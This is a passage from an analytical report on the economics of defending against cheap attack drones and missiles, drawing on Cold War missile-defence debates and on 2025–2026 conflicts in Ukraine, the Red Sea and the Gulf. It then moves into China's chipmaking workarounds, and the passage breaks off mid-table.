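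Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led a Pentagon study, *Damage Limiting* (1964), which covered shelters, bomber defence and missile defence. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) writes that the study found the Soviet Union could overwhelm any investment in these defences with a larger attack that cost less. McNamara came to a similar conclusion. He estimated that a full Soviet missile defence would cost $20–25 billion, while the United States had spent about $1.2 billion on developing decoys and other devices to get its own missiles through. The defence would therefore cost roughly 17 to 21 times as much, but this overstates the attacker's advantage because the $1.2 billion excludes the cost of producing the devices and fitting them to missiles.

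The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to build a newer system, Nike-X, anyway. *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Vance) to President Johnson* put the cost of their plan at $10 billion for 25 cities and $20 billion for 50. According to the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting*, one of their arguments was that a defence would make Soviet leaders less certain of the outcome if they considered starting a nuclear war. An earlier paper, *NIKE ZEUS Deploy 30 SEP 1961*, had argued that the Soviet Union would have to divert some of its missiles to getting past the defence, even though costs favoured the attacker.

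McNamara rejected a defence of cities against a heavy Soviet attack because he expected the Soviet Union, which could afford to overcome it, to add missiles until the United States was no safer than before. But he thought a limited system might be worth its $4 billion, partly because China would have few missiles. If China had 75 in the mid-1970s, the system might keep American deaths below two million, and if China had no more than 25, perhaps nobody would die.

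Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, turned this reasoning into a rule. Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a defence against nuclear missiles. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Nitze said that such a defence had to meet three conditions before it was deployed. It had to be effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding defence had to be cheap enough that the other side had no incentive to add offence (quoted in Costlow, 2022, *A Curious Criterion*). The State Department's *Editorial Note* places the speech in the preparations for arms talks with the Soviet Union.

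"At the margin" means comparing the next unit of defence with the next unit of attack. A defence with very expensive radars could meet the criterion if each extra interceptor were cheap. In the drone example, a defender who fires again after each miss needs 1.25 interceptors on average to stop one drone. An interceptor would therefore have to cost less than $28,000 to beat a $35,000 drone at the margin. The $1 million interceptor costs about 36 times that limit.

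Nitze did not think American technology could meet the criterion at the time, though he hoped for a breakthrough. A Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 per cent as much as the defence. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that most countermeasures would cost more than critics of SDI said, and that technology would keep changing the costs on both sides.

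Costlow, a former Pentagon official who worked on missile defence policy, objects to using the criterion as a veto. He argues that it assumes the rival knows the true costs, wants to overcome the defence, can afford to, and does not already believe it can overcome it. He adds that nobody applies the criterion to other weapons, such as a $13 billion aircraft carrier that a much cheaper weapon could sink. The carrier comparison is weak, because a navy buys a carrier to launch aircraft, while an interceptor's only job is to stop weapons. His point about the assumptions is better. A poor attacker may be unable to respond to a defence, even one that costs far more than the attacker's missiles, but a rich and determined attacker can, and Nitze was negotiating with such a rival.

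### Making a rival spend

A country can also exploit bad exchange ratios. A cost-imposing strategy is a choice of weapons or plans, usually in peacetime, that leads a rival to spend more on its response than the choice cost. According to Ekman, McNamara used this argument in January 1966 to justify buying bombers. The Soviet Union fielded more than 10,000 anti-aircraft missile systems and, by one appraisal, spent $120 billion on these missiles, or $10 million for each of the 12,000 miles of border it had to guard.

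McNamara's positions on bombers and on missile defence were consistent, because in both cases he wanted the Soviet Union to pay for the expensive defence. It is harder to show that the strategy worked. Soviet leaders might have built much of their air defence anyway, and a fair accounting would include the price of the American bombers.

In *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, Mahnken (2017) advises planners to think in three moves: an action, the rival's response and a further action that takes advantage of the response. He also warns that the United States had recently been the target of such strategies. Cheap drones fit this pattern well, because a country that pays 29 times as much as its attacker may be responding as the attacker hoped.

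### When both sides spend more

The four-step argument assumes that a bigger budget brings a better defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this depends on the kind of conflict. It examines what happens if attacker and defender increase their forces in the same proportion.

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can break through at any of ten points along a front. Each point has room for at most one unit of force, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to get past it. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker puts everything at one point, meets a tenth of a unit there and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, it is 0.8 again, and with five each, nothing gets through,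 because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can fit only one.

In what Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling, more spending first helps the attacker exploit gaps, then helps the defender close them. A defender who hasn't yet spent enough to close the gaps might gain a lot by spending more, even if the attacker keeps pace.

They doubt that missile defence works this way. They use a simple model in which the defender spreads its interceptors evenly over the incoming missiles:

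expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. If both sides double their numbers, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. To close every gap, the defender would need enough interceptors to form a virtual wall around the target, but the interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were that many.

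The table applies the formula to the $35,000 drone and the $1 million interceptor, assuming every drone hits unless something stops it. In each row, the defender buys enough interceptors to keep the expected number of hits at four.

| Drones | Interceptors per drone | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | $0.7 million | $20 million | 29 |
| 100 | 2 | $3.5 million | $200 million | 57 |
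| 500 | 3 | $17.5 million | $1.5 billion | 86 |

Each time the number of drones in an attack grows fivefold, the defender needs one more interceptor per drone. A ratio of 29 is therefore too low for protecting a target that can survive only a few hits. As attacks grow, the defender must spend more both in total and relative to the attacker.

Defensive drones might do better than missiles. They can hover and coordinate their positions, and each can deal with several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might cover all the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. They expect growing swarms to help attackers first.

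### A defence with mains power

If chips stopped improving, a ground defence would have one clear advantage over a drone, because it can use mains power and keep adding chips. A site with twenty data-centre chips might use 20 kilowatts for computing, a thousand times as much as a drone with a 20-watt computer. Nobody seems to have measured how much the extra computing helps in battle, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning.

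Missile defence is an early example. Nike-Zeus's radars turned mechanically and could track only a few objects at a time, so a large attack would have overwhelmed them. Its successor, Nike-X, had phased-array radars, which stay still and steer their beams electronically, about a million times faster than mechanical radars. It also had a quicker interceptor, which could wait until the atmosphere had separated light decoys from real warheads. Better electronics on the ground thus removed two of the attacker's advantages. McNamara still believed the Soviet Union could overcome the system by adding missiles.

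Computing would help most if the defender were wasting shots. If better tracking raised an interceptor's success rate from 80 to 95 per cent, a defender who fires again after each miss would spend about 30 times as much as the attacker instead of 36. If the attacker used four decoys per drone and the defender learned to recognise them all, the ratio would fall much further, from 91 to 18.

The largest gain would come from using the ground computers to make the interceptor cheaper. If radar and computers on the ground did the tracking and steering, the interceptor would need little more than a motor, a radio and a warhead. If each interceptor cost $20,000 and succeeded 70 per cent of the time, stopping a drone would cost about $29,000, less than the drone's own price. This defence would meet Nitze's criterion if the attacker could not jam the radio link. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*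 (2025) agrees that cheap interceptors are part of the answer but places more emphasis on sharing data, so that any sensor can direct any weapon.

Lasers also benefit from a large power supply. The Modern War Institute says that each shot could cost less than $10. But however little the shots cost, a laser can aim at only one drone at a time. If it needs five seconds per drone, and the drones are in range for one minute, it can stop 12. If 50 arrive together, 38 get past.

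Large numbers of drones can cancel the defender's advantage when launchers or ammunition, rather than computing, limit the defence. The advantage is also smaller when the drone's task is easy. A drone needs little more than a building's coordinates to attack it, and the guidance units that Ukraine uses against vehicles already run on cheap chips. Troops near the front have no mains power and may have to move often, so their computers face some of the same limits as the drone's.

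The attacker has data centres too, and Ferguson expects large drone forces to run from them, and thinks that AI will favour major powers for this reason. The defender therefore gains most from a hardware stall if it can jam the radio link and force each drone to rely on its onboard computing. The defender also has to protect its own equipment, since large radars and computer sites make good targets. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, an early Cold War study, recommended hardening and dispersing the data processing and communications of American defences.

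### Other ways to protect a target

A defender wants the target to keep working, and shooting down drones is only one way to achieve that. Costlow cites a Second World War example from Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, two RAND economists. The Allies wanted to stop enemy ships from doing their job, and laying mines could do that more cheaply while sinking fewer ships. Judging methods by the number of ships sunk for a given effort would have undervalued mines.

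Hardening a target reduces the damage from a hit. Suppose a $3 million shelter cuts the loss from $50 million to $5 million. Firing one interceptor at each drone would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent $4 million of damage on average, but a second would prevent only $800,000. The defender could fire one interceptor per drone instead of three, and the shelter would pay for itself by the second drone. Some targets, such as a large radar or a ship, are hard to shelter.

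Dispersal makes each target less valuable. If the defender divides the $50 million target into ten separate parts, the attacker needs at least ten drones to destroy them all. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* suggests that using many cheap satellites would likewise make an attack cost more than it was worth. On the ground, however, dispersal makes interception harder because short-range defences have to cover more places.

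Striking launchers can make defence cheaper than attack. If a $2 million missile destroys a launcher that would have sent 100 more drones, the defender has paid $20,000 for each launch it prevented, less than the attacker paid to build each drone. The Modern War Institute notes that air defence sensors help the defender find launchers because they reveal where attacks come from. But a crew that launches from a truck can drive away within minutes, and a strike on another country's territory may widen the war.

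Deterrence aims to prevent an attack by threatening something worse in return. After Kent's study, American policy relied more on nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, and less on limiting the damage. Costlow argues that defences can deter too. An attacker who needs more than 200 missiles to get past a defence has to consider that such a launch would look like the start of an all-out nuclear attack. The threat is less believable against cheap drones, because few governments would start a major war over one $50 million target. An attacker with little to lose may also not fear retaliation.

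## What defence against cheap drones has cost

Ukraine, the US Navy in the Red Sea, Israel and the Gulf states have recently had to stop large numbers of cheap attack drones. The best-known model is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes there. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts its manufacturing cost at as little as $35,000, while AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, gives a range of $25,000 to $40,000. Russia builds its own version, the Geran.

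These defenders at first relied heavily on missiles designed for harder targets. The prices below come from CSIS's *Last Rounds?* and *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), and from Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026), which reports Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates.

| Interceptor | Price | Multiple of a $35,000 drone | Usual targets |
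|---|---|---|---|
| SM-3, from ships | up to $28 million | – | Ballistic missiles |
| THAAD, from the ground | $12 million | – | Ballistic missiles |
| Patriot, from the ground | $4 million | 114 | Ballistic and cruise missiles |
| SM-6, from ships | $4 million | 114 | Aircraft and missiles |
| AIM-120, mostly from aircraft | $1.03 million | 29 | Aircraft and drones |
| AIM-9X Sidewinder, from aircraft | $447,000 | 13 | Aircraft and drones |
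| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 | 0.06–0.14 | Drones |

A ballistic missile is a rocket that climbs very high and then falls on its target at several times the speed of sound. An Iranian one costs roughly $1–2 million, according to *Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks*, an article reposted on Seenthis. Defenders usually fire about two interceptors at each incoming weapon, Middle East Eye reports. Two Patriot interceptors cost four to eight times as much as a ballistic missile, but about 230 times as much as a Shahed.

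### Ukraine

Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the Ukrainian website Texty. Figures for the share of drones stopped come from Ukraine's government and armed forces. They count drones that jamming sent off course as stopped, and some totals also include decoys.

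Missiles alone could not have stopped so many drones. In October, Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all types, according to the Ukrainian General Staff's count in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). At $35,000 each, the drones would have cost about $227 million. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each would have cost nearly $26 billion, and the manufacturer made only 620 of the current model in 2025. CSIS estimates that Ukraine has received more than 600 Patriot interceptors during the war. At October's rate, with one fired at each drone, those would have lasted about three days.

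By the middle of 2025, drones were overwhelming Ukraine's missile defences, and its allies could not resupply them fast enough. Ukraine turned increasingly to interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that usually ram the attacker or explode beside it. Military Times reports that Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025. By early 2026 they accounted for a third of the aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine, and in February for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80 per cent in December to 90 per cent in March, although Russia was attacking in record numbers.

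Ukrainian officials say the interceptors succeed over 60 per cent of the time. But Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that they flew about 6,300 missions in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four flights. The higher figure may leave out flights in which the pilot never reached a target. At $4,000 per interceptor, each kill costs about $6,700 at the higher success rate and $17,000 at the lower one, even if every interceptor is lost. In both cases the defender spends less than the attacker, so the interceptors pass Nitze's test against ordinary Shaheds, though this calculation leaves out radars and crews.

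Crews may have been scarcer than interceptors. CSIS reports that Ukraine's defence ministry delivered nearly 950 anti-Shahed interceptors a day in December 2025, or about 29,000 in the month, more than four times the number of flights in February.

Russia responded by fitting some drones with infrared spotlights to blind the interceptors' pilots and others with air-to-air missiles. It also used decoys made of foam and plywood, which made up about a third of the drones in its mass attacks. The most effective change was adding jet engines. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026, 1,500 in July and more than 2,730 in September. According to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), they fly at up to 650 kilometres per hour. At that speed a drone covers 10 kilometres in 55 seconds, while an ordinary Shahed takes over three minutes.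 An interceptor slower than the drone can hit it only if the interceptor is already ahead of it.

| Period in 2026 | Ordinary drones stopped | Jet drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | over 90% | 55% |
| October | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% |

President Zelensky gave the September figures, which are from UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at* (2026). The other figures are from the General Staff, and UNN reported the November ones in *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. The November figure for ordinary drones includes decoys.

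Based on October's percentages, about 3,900 of the 6,473 drones had jet engines, and Ukraine stopped nearly 2,600 of those. Jet-powered drones made up about three-fifths of the drones launched but more than four-fifths of the 1,600 or so that got through. The estimate of nearly 2,600 stopped is close to the Ukrainian Air Force's separate count of 2,688, reported in UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026).

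Ukraine recovered quickly, but perhaps not cheaply. The General Staff credited November's results to aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles, jamming, mobile gun teams and drone units together, without saying how many jet drones each had stopped. Stopping one costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukraine has working prototypes of faster interceptors, but a member of its parliament's defence committee told NV that the main difficulty was making them cheaply in large numbers. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

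A cheap interceptor protects more than it costs. Even at $17,000 per kill, it is worth using against a drone that threatens only a few cars or the roof of a house. A Patriot is worth firing at a drone only to protect something very valuable, such as a power station, and only if Ukraine won't need that interceptor for a ballistic missile. The Air Force listed only 11 ballistic missiles destroyed in October, and the General Staff said that month that it needed more weapons to stop them.

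### The Red Sea

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in late 2023, using drones, cruise missiles, anti-ship ballistic missiles and later explosive boats. In January 2025 the US Navy said it had fired nearly 400 munitions in 15 months, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. These included 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s and 20 other missiles. The ships also fired their five-inch guns, which have some use against aircraft, as TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* explains. The Navy's tally doesn't include how many weapons the Houthis launched or what share of them the Navy stopped.

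*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives prices of about $2 million for an SM-2 and $4 million for an SM-6, so the missiles of those two types alone cost about $560 million. The Navy secretary gave a higher total in April 2024, when he told senators that his ships had faced about 130 attacks and used nearly $1 billion worth of munitions, probably including cruise missiles fired at Houthi sites in Yemen (Fabey and Roaten, 2024). Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military intervention, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $1.8 billion for interceptors used in the year from October 2023, apparently including those that defended Israel.

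Even the largest sum is only about 0.2 per cent of a year's American defence budget, so the loss of missiles was a bigger problem than the expense. Responsible Statecraft estimates that between 2023 and mid-2025 the defence of ships and of Israel reduced American stocks of SM-2s by 3 per cent, SM-6s by 17 per cent and SM-3s by 33 per cent. The SM-3 is meant for intercepting ballistic missiles, and the Navy used it mainly to protect Israel. Drones would have reduced stocks further if the Navy had kept using its best missiles against them, but by mid-2024 it was shooting them down with Sidewinders and Hellfires, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars each.

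The expense of defending the warships was easy to justify. One destroyer costs about $2 billion, more than three times as much as the SM-2s and SM-6s together, and no Houthi weapon hit an American warship. Protecting trade was harder. The Houthis sank two merchant ships in 2024 and two more in July 2025, and most large container lines sent their ships round Africa. A few successful attacks were enough to keep the risk of losing a ship high for shipping lines and their insurers, so the Houthis could disrupt trade even while the Navy stopped most of what they launched.

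### Iran's attacks in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Iran attacked Israel for twelve days with about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones, by Israel's count. Israel's defence ministry said it had stopped 86 per cent of the missiles and over 99 per cent of the drones. The drones took hours to arrive, which gave aircraft time to intercept them. The ballistic missiles arrived within minutes and accounted for most of the cost of the defence. American forces alone fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and around 80 SM-3s, according to CSIS. Replacing these would cost roughly $3–4 billion, depending on which versions of the SM-3 they used.

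A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated mainly against Gulf states. On the first day, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported intercepting 132 of 137 ballistic missiles and 195 of 209 drones; the other five missiles fell into the sea (Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*). CSIS counted 1,422 drones and 246 missiles launched at the UAE from 1 to 8 March, about 55 per cent of all the attacks it recorded in the region in that period.

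Later official figures are less useful. The UAE stopped giving separate figures for weapons detected and weapons intercepted. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) thought this was because Iran could infer from each reported interception that the UAE had one interceptor fewer. In June the Gulf states said they had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). That total doesn't separate missiles from drones, so nobody can use it to work out a cost.

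CBO estimates that by 1 August the war had cost the United States about $38 billion, including $13.1 billion to replace interceptors. The Pentagon did not answer CBO's questions, so the estimate relies on public information. Yeni Şafak's *US expends 70+ interceptors in single Iranian strike on Jordan* repeats what officials told The Wall Street Journal, that the United States had used about 1,700 Patriots, more than 200 THAAD interceptors and 150 Standard Missiles by mid-July. CBO's estimate is consistent with those numbers. At CBO's prices, replacing the Patriots and THAAD interceptors would cost about $9.2 billion.

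Most of that money probably went on stopping ballistic missiles. CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots or SM-6s at cheap drones. They used guns on helicopters and aeroplanes, and air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million, because they had too few cheap interceptors. The American bill is therefore weak evidence of what it costs to stop drones, though commentators often cite it as such. The Gulf states did use Patriots against Shaheds, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

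#### How fast the interceptors ran down

Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. At that pace, firing two American Patriot interceptors at each missile, with no other defences, would have used up the stock, which CSIS estimates at 2,330, in about nine days. But within a week Iran's missile launches had fallen by 90 per cent and its drone launches by 83 per cent. Strikes on launchers probably caused much of this drop, and an analyst quoted by The New Arab thought that people often overlooked how many interceptors such strikes save.

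CSIS estimates that American forces used 1,060 to 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the 39 days before the April ceasefire. After fighting resumed, it estimated that 759 to 827 Patriots remained by late July, along with 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452 THAADs before the war (Stars and Stripes (2026)). The real numbers are secret, and in April CSIS had put the pre-war THAAD stock at only about 360. El Balad's *نيويورك تايمز* (2026), which relays The New York Times, gives a remaining Patriot stock of just under 1,700, about twice CSIS's figure. The officials behind that number may have counted new deliveries and older types of interceptor that CSIS excludes.

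Estimates for the Gulf states vary even more. JINSA, an American research group, thought the UAE and Kuwait might have used about 75 per cent of their Patriots and Bahrain 87 per cent, according to The Jerusalem Post. PIR Center (2026) cites an expert who thought the UAE had used around 200 interceptors, out of perhaps 1,000 for its Patriot and THAAD systems together. The estimates may differ partly because they are from different dates.

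The United States could afford more interceptors but could not get them quickly. The army asked for $12.2 billion to buy 2,798 Patriots in fiscal year 2027, up from $1.3 billion the year before, according to The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026). In July the army signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for deliveries until 2032. Mark Cancian of CSIS said missiles ordered now would arrive in three to five years, and those arriving now were funded in 2023 (Army Times (2026)). No new THAAD interceptor has reached American forces since August 2023. CBO thinks rebuilding the stocks could take at least five years, even with faster production.

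American leaders denied that there was a shortage, and President Trump claimed "virtually unlimited" supplies of mid- to high-grade ammunition (CBS News, *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates*). But a Pentagon inspector general's report found "strategic inventory shortfalls", and in November *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) described a few stocks as critically short. The shortage did not stop the United States from fighting Iran. It mainly increased the risk in a war with China, which has far more missiles.

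#### What the interceptors protected

The $13.1 billion can be compared only roughly with the damage prevented. The officials' figures add up to about 2,050 interceptors. At two for each target, American forces engaged about 1,000 targets at about $13 million each. The interceptors were worth their cost if the average weapon, most often a ballistic missile, would otherwise have done more than $13 million in damage. A fighter jet costs several times that amount, and the THAAD radar that Iran destroyed cost about $500 million.

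The weapons that got through also did a lot of damage. UA.News' *Reuters*, a summary of the news agency's investigation, reports at least 135 strikes by Iran and its allies on 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf and Iraq. Two strikes destroyed cooling units at Qatar's Ras Laffan gas plant, which may take three to five years to restore. At least four major facilities will need a year or more. Gulf governments often blamed debris from intercepted weapons, but experts told Reuters that debris was unlikely to have caused most of the damage to critical equipment at so many sites. Official interception rates may therefore be overstated. Still, if 7,000 more missiles and drones had got through, the damage would almost certainly have exceeded the cost of the interceptors.

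Iran changed its methods as the war went on. It began with 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then fired between 190 and 392 weapons a day for the rest of the week, a pace it could sustain for longer. It also attacked the Gulf economies. Nearly 70 per cent of the weapons that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or specific oil facilities, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

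Later, Iran used ballistic missiles whose warheads split into several projectiles. American forces fired 60 to 70 Patriot interceptors and more than a dozen THAAD interceptors against one such attack on an air base in Jordan, but some projectiles still hit aircraft. The interceptors cost roughly $400 million.

### Guns, rockets and jamming

Shells are much cheaper than missiles, but a ground-based gun reaches only a few kilometres, so it protects only one site. CSIS calls the American C-RAM, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun, excellent for defending a single site, though falling shells make it dangerous to use over towns. Helicopters and fighters with guns can cover more ground, but flying a fighter for an hour costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a patrol that shoots down one drone may cost more than the drone.

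The APKWS guided rocket is an old unguided rocket with a laser seeker added. It usually costs around $30,000, about as much as a Shahed. It flies towards a laser spot that somebody has to keep on the target, and cloud or fog can block the beam. CSIS describes the American Coyote and Roadrunner interceptor drones as low-cost, but a Coyote costs roughly $100,000, many times as much as a Ukrainian interceptor. A defender who uses one Coyote per Shahed spends about three times what the attacker does.

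Jamming uses no ammunition, and a drone that loses satellite navigation may drift off course or crash. Attackers can counter jamming with better antennas, and CSIS reports that a Russian-made Geran-2 found in the UAE had a jam-resistant navigation system. A drone with onboard AI guidance may not need the satellite signal. Jamming also affects civilian aircraft, and a drone sent off course can still hit a house.

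### Lasers

A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone for several seconds, until the skin burns through or something inside fails. Britain's DragonFire and Israel's Iron Beam have attracted attention because their shots are cheap. The British defence ministry puts a DragonFire shot at about £10, and Israeli officials put an Iron Beam shot at a few dollars, but these figures cover little more than electricity.

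The British government and its contractors spent about £100 million developing DragonFire. In November 2025 the defence ministry signed a £316 million contract for the first operational systems, which the navy expects to start using in 2027. If these lasers shot down 1,000 drones during their lifetime, each kill would cost about £416,000. They would have to shoot down about 16,000 to bring the cost per kill down to the price of a Shahed. These figures overstate the cost of adding more lasers, which will not need the same development, and leave out crews, repairs, radar and the ship's power supply.

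The price of a Patriot interceptor excludes its launcher and radar, just as a laser's cost per shot excludes the equipment that fires it. But a defender who fires more Patriots must buy more interceptors, while nearly all of a laser's cost is the same whether it fires or not. A laser therefore costs least per shot where attacks are frequent and concentrated, such as at an air base near a hostile border. At a site that sees one drone a year, a few spare interceptors would cost far less than a laser.

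Limited range makes the problem worse. Iron Beam reaches about 10 kilometres, and Britain keeps DragonFire's range secret. A laser with a 10-kilometre range covers about 314 square kilometres, so a country the size of Ukraine would need more than 1,900 of them to cover its whole territory, and hills and buildings would still leave gaps. Rain, fog, cloud and dust also weaken the beam, so the defender needs another weapon for bad weather.

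Evidence from combat is limited. Israel says less powerful lasers shot down dozens of drones launched by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, in late 2024, but it has not said how many they missed. The Israeli army received its first full-power Iron Beam in December 2025, after the government ordered more than $500 million worth of the systems. In British trials DragonFire shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres per hour, as fast as Russia's jets, but the trials don't show how well it would cope with several at once.

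### How long the costly defence had to last

Ukraine used expensive missiles against ordinary Shaheds while it developed cheaper interceptor drones, and by early 2026 it was stopping about nine in ten. When Russia introduced jet-powered drones, Ukraine needed scarce missiles again, at least until it could mass-produce faster interceptors. A defender may need to fall back on expensive weapons in this way each time the attacker makes a large improvement. Russia's improvement came from a new engine, so a halt in chip progress would not have prevented it.

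CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot, THAAD and the Standard Missiles for stopping ballistic missiles, so defenders will have to rely on these expensive interceptors for years. Slow production is a bigger problem than their price, since a ballistic missile costs the attacker $1 million or more. Cheap defences against drones help indirectly by saving the interceptors for ballistic missiles.

Wealth gave the United States time to develop defences against drones. CSIS reports that the Pentagon began this work about a decade ago, at a measured pace, and sped up after Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine. In 2026 American forces still lacked enough cheap interceptors and had to use million-dollar missiles. They also had a $35,000 copy of the Shahed, called LUCAS, but too few to match Iran's salvos. Ukraine, whose economy is roughly a tenth the size of Russia's, could not wait and was making interceptor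 drones by the tens of thousands.

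## Buying a place at the front of chipmaking

China overpays for chips because it cannot buy EUV machines, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. The countries ahead of China also pay, through factory subsidies and lost sales.

### Printing fine lines with older light

ASML is allowed to sell China only machines that use deep ultraviolet light, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. This light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In one exposure, the best of these older machines can print parallel lines no closer than about 80 nm apart. Yet the closest wires in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, are 32.5 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut the processor open to work out how SMIC, China's leading foundry, had made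 it. SMIC calls the process N+3.

If a chipmaker splits the pattern over several exposures, each has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres. For the finest regular patterns, SMIC appears to use a method that avoids some of this alignment. Ahmad and Wagner infer these steps for the fins of the transistors:

1. The machine prints lines 128 nm apart.
2. SMIC coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line.
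3. It removes the original lines, which leaves two strips of film for each line, 64 nm apart.
4. It coats and etches the strips in the same way, which leaves lines 32 nm apart.

Further exposures then cut the lines to length and remove unwanted ones. Every round adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, so a wafer spends longer in the factory and occupies more machines. Each round also adds errors. The wires in the Kirin's finest layer alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, a sign that the two rounds of film were not exactly equal.

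SMIC's N+3 process achieved the density the company wanted, with 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of N6, an older TSMC process that needs only double patterning for its closest wires, but about half the 224 million of N3P, the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also finds N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

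Extra steps lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If a process has 40 additional steps and each ruins 0.5 per cent of the chips, only 82 per cent survive them (0.995⁴⁰). Large chips suffer most, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area of the die)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei's newer Ascend AI chips have smaller dies. The 2025 model, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them made by TSMC. The newer Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm² each. At the same defect density, 18 per cent of the larger dies would work and 35 per cent of the smaller ones, so each wafer of smaller dies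 would yield about twice as much usable silicon.

The evidence on price is old and second-hand. Asia Times relays a Financial Times report, apparently from early 2024, that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for similar processes and that its 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If SMIC charged that much more per wafer, each working chip cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC (1.45 × 3). If it charged that much more per finished chip, SMIC or the Chinese state absorbed most of the extra production cost. SMIC's yields have probably improved since then.

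Each further step is likely to cost more. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm generation, but this would require quadruple patterning for another layer of wires. The process after that might reach 164 million by moving power wires to the back of the wafer. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

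Density is also a poor guide to energy use. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 per cent more work than the Kirin's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does 5.4 times as much work per joule. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better design, which a new lithography machine would not give Huawei.

### More chips and more electricity

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. In 2025 its CloudMatrix 384 connected 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's GB200 rack connected 72 GPUs. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's system did about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per second and had 3.6 times as much memory. But it drew about four times as much power, so each operation took 2.3 times as much energy.

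The next pair, Huawei's Atlas 950 and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, reached customers in 2026. The table compares one Atlas 950 cabinet with one Vera Rubin rack, using the companies' published specifications.

| | Atlas 950, one cabinet | Vera Rubin NVL72, one rack |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 64 | 72 |
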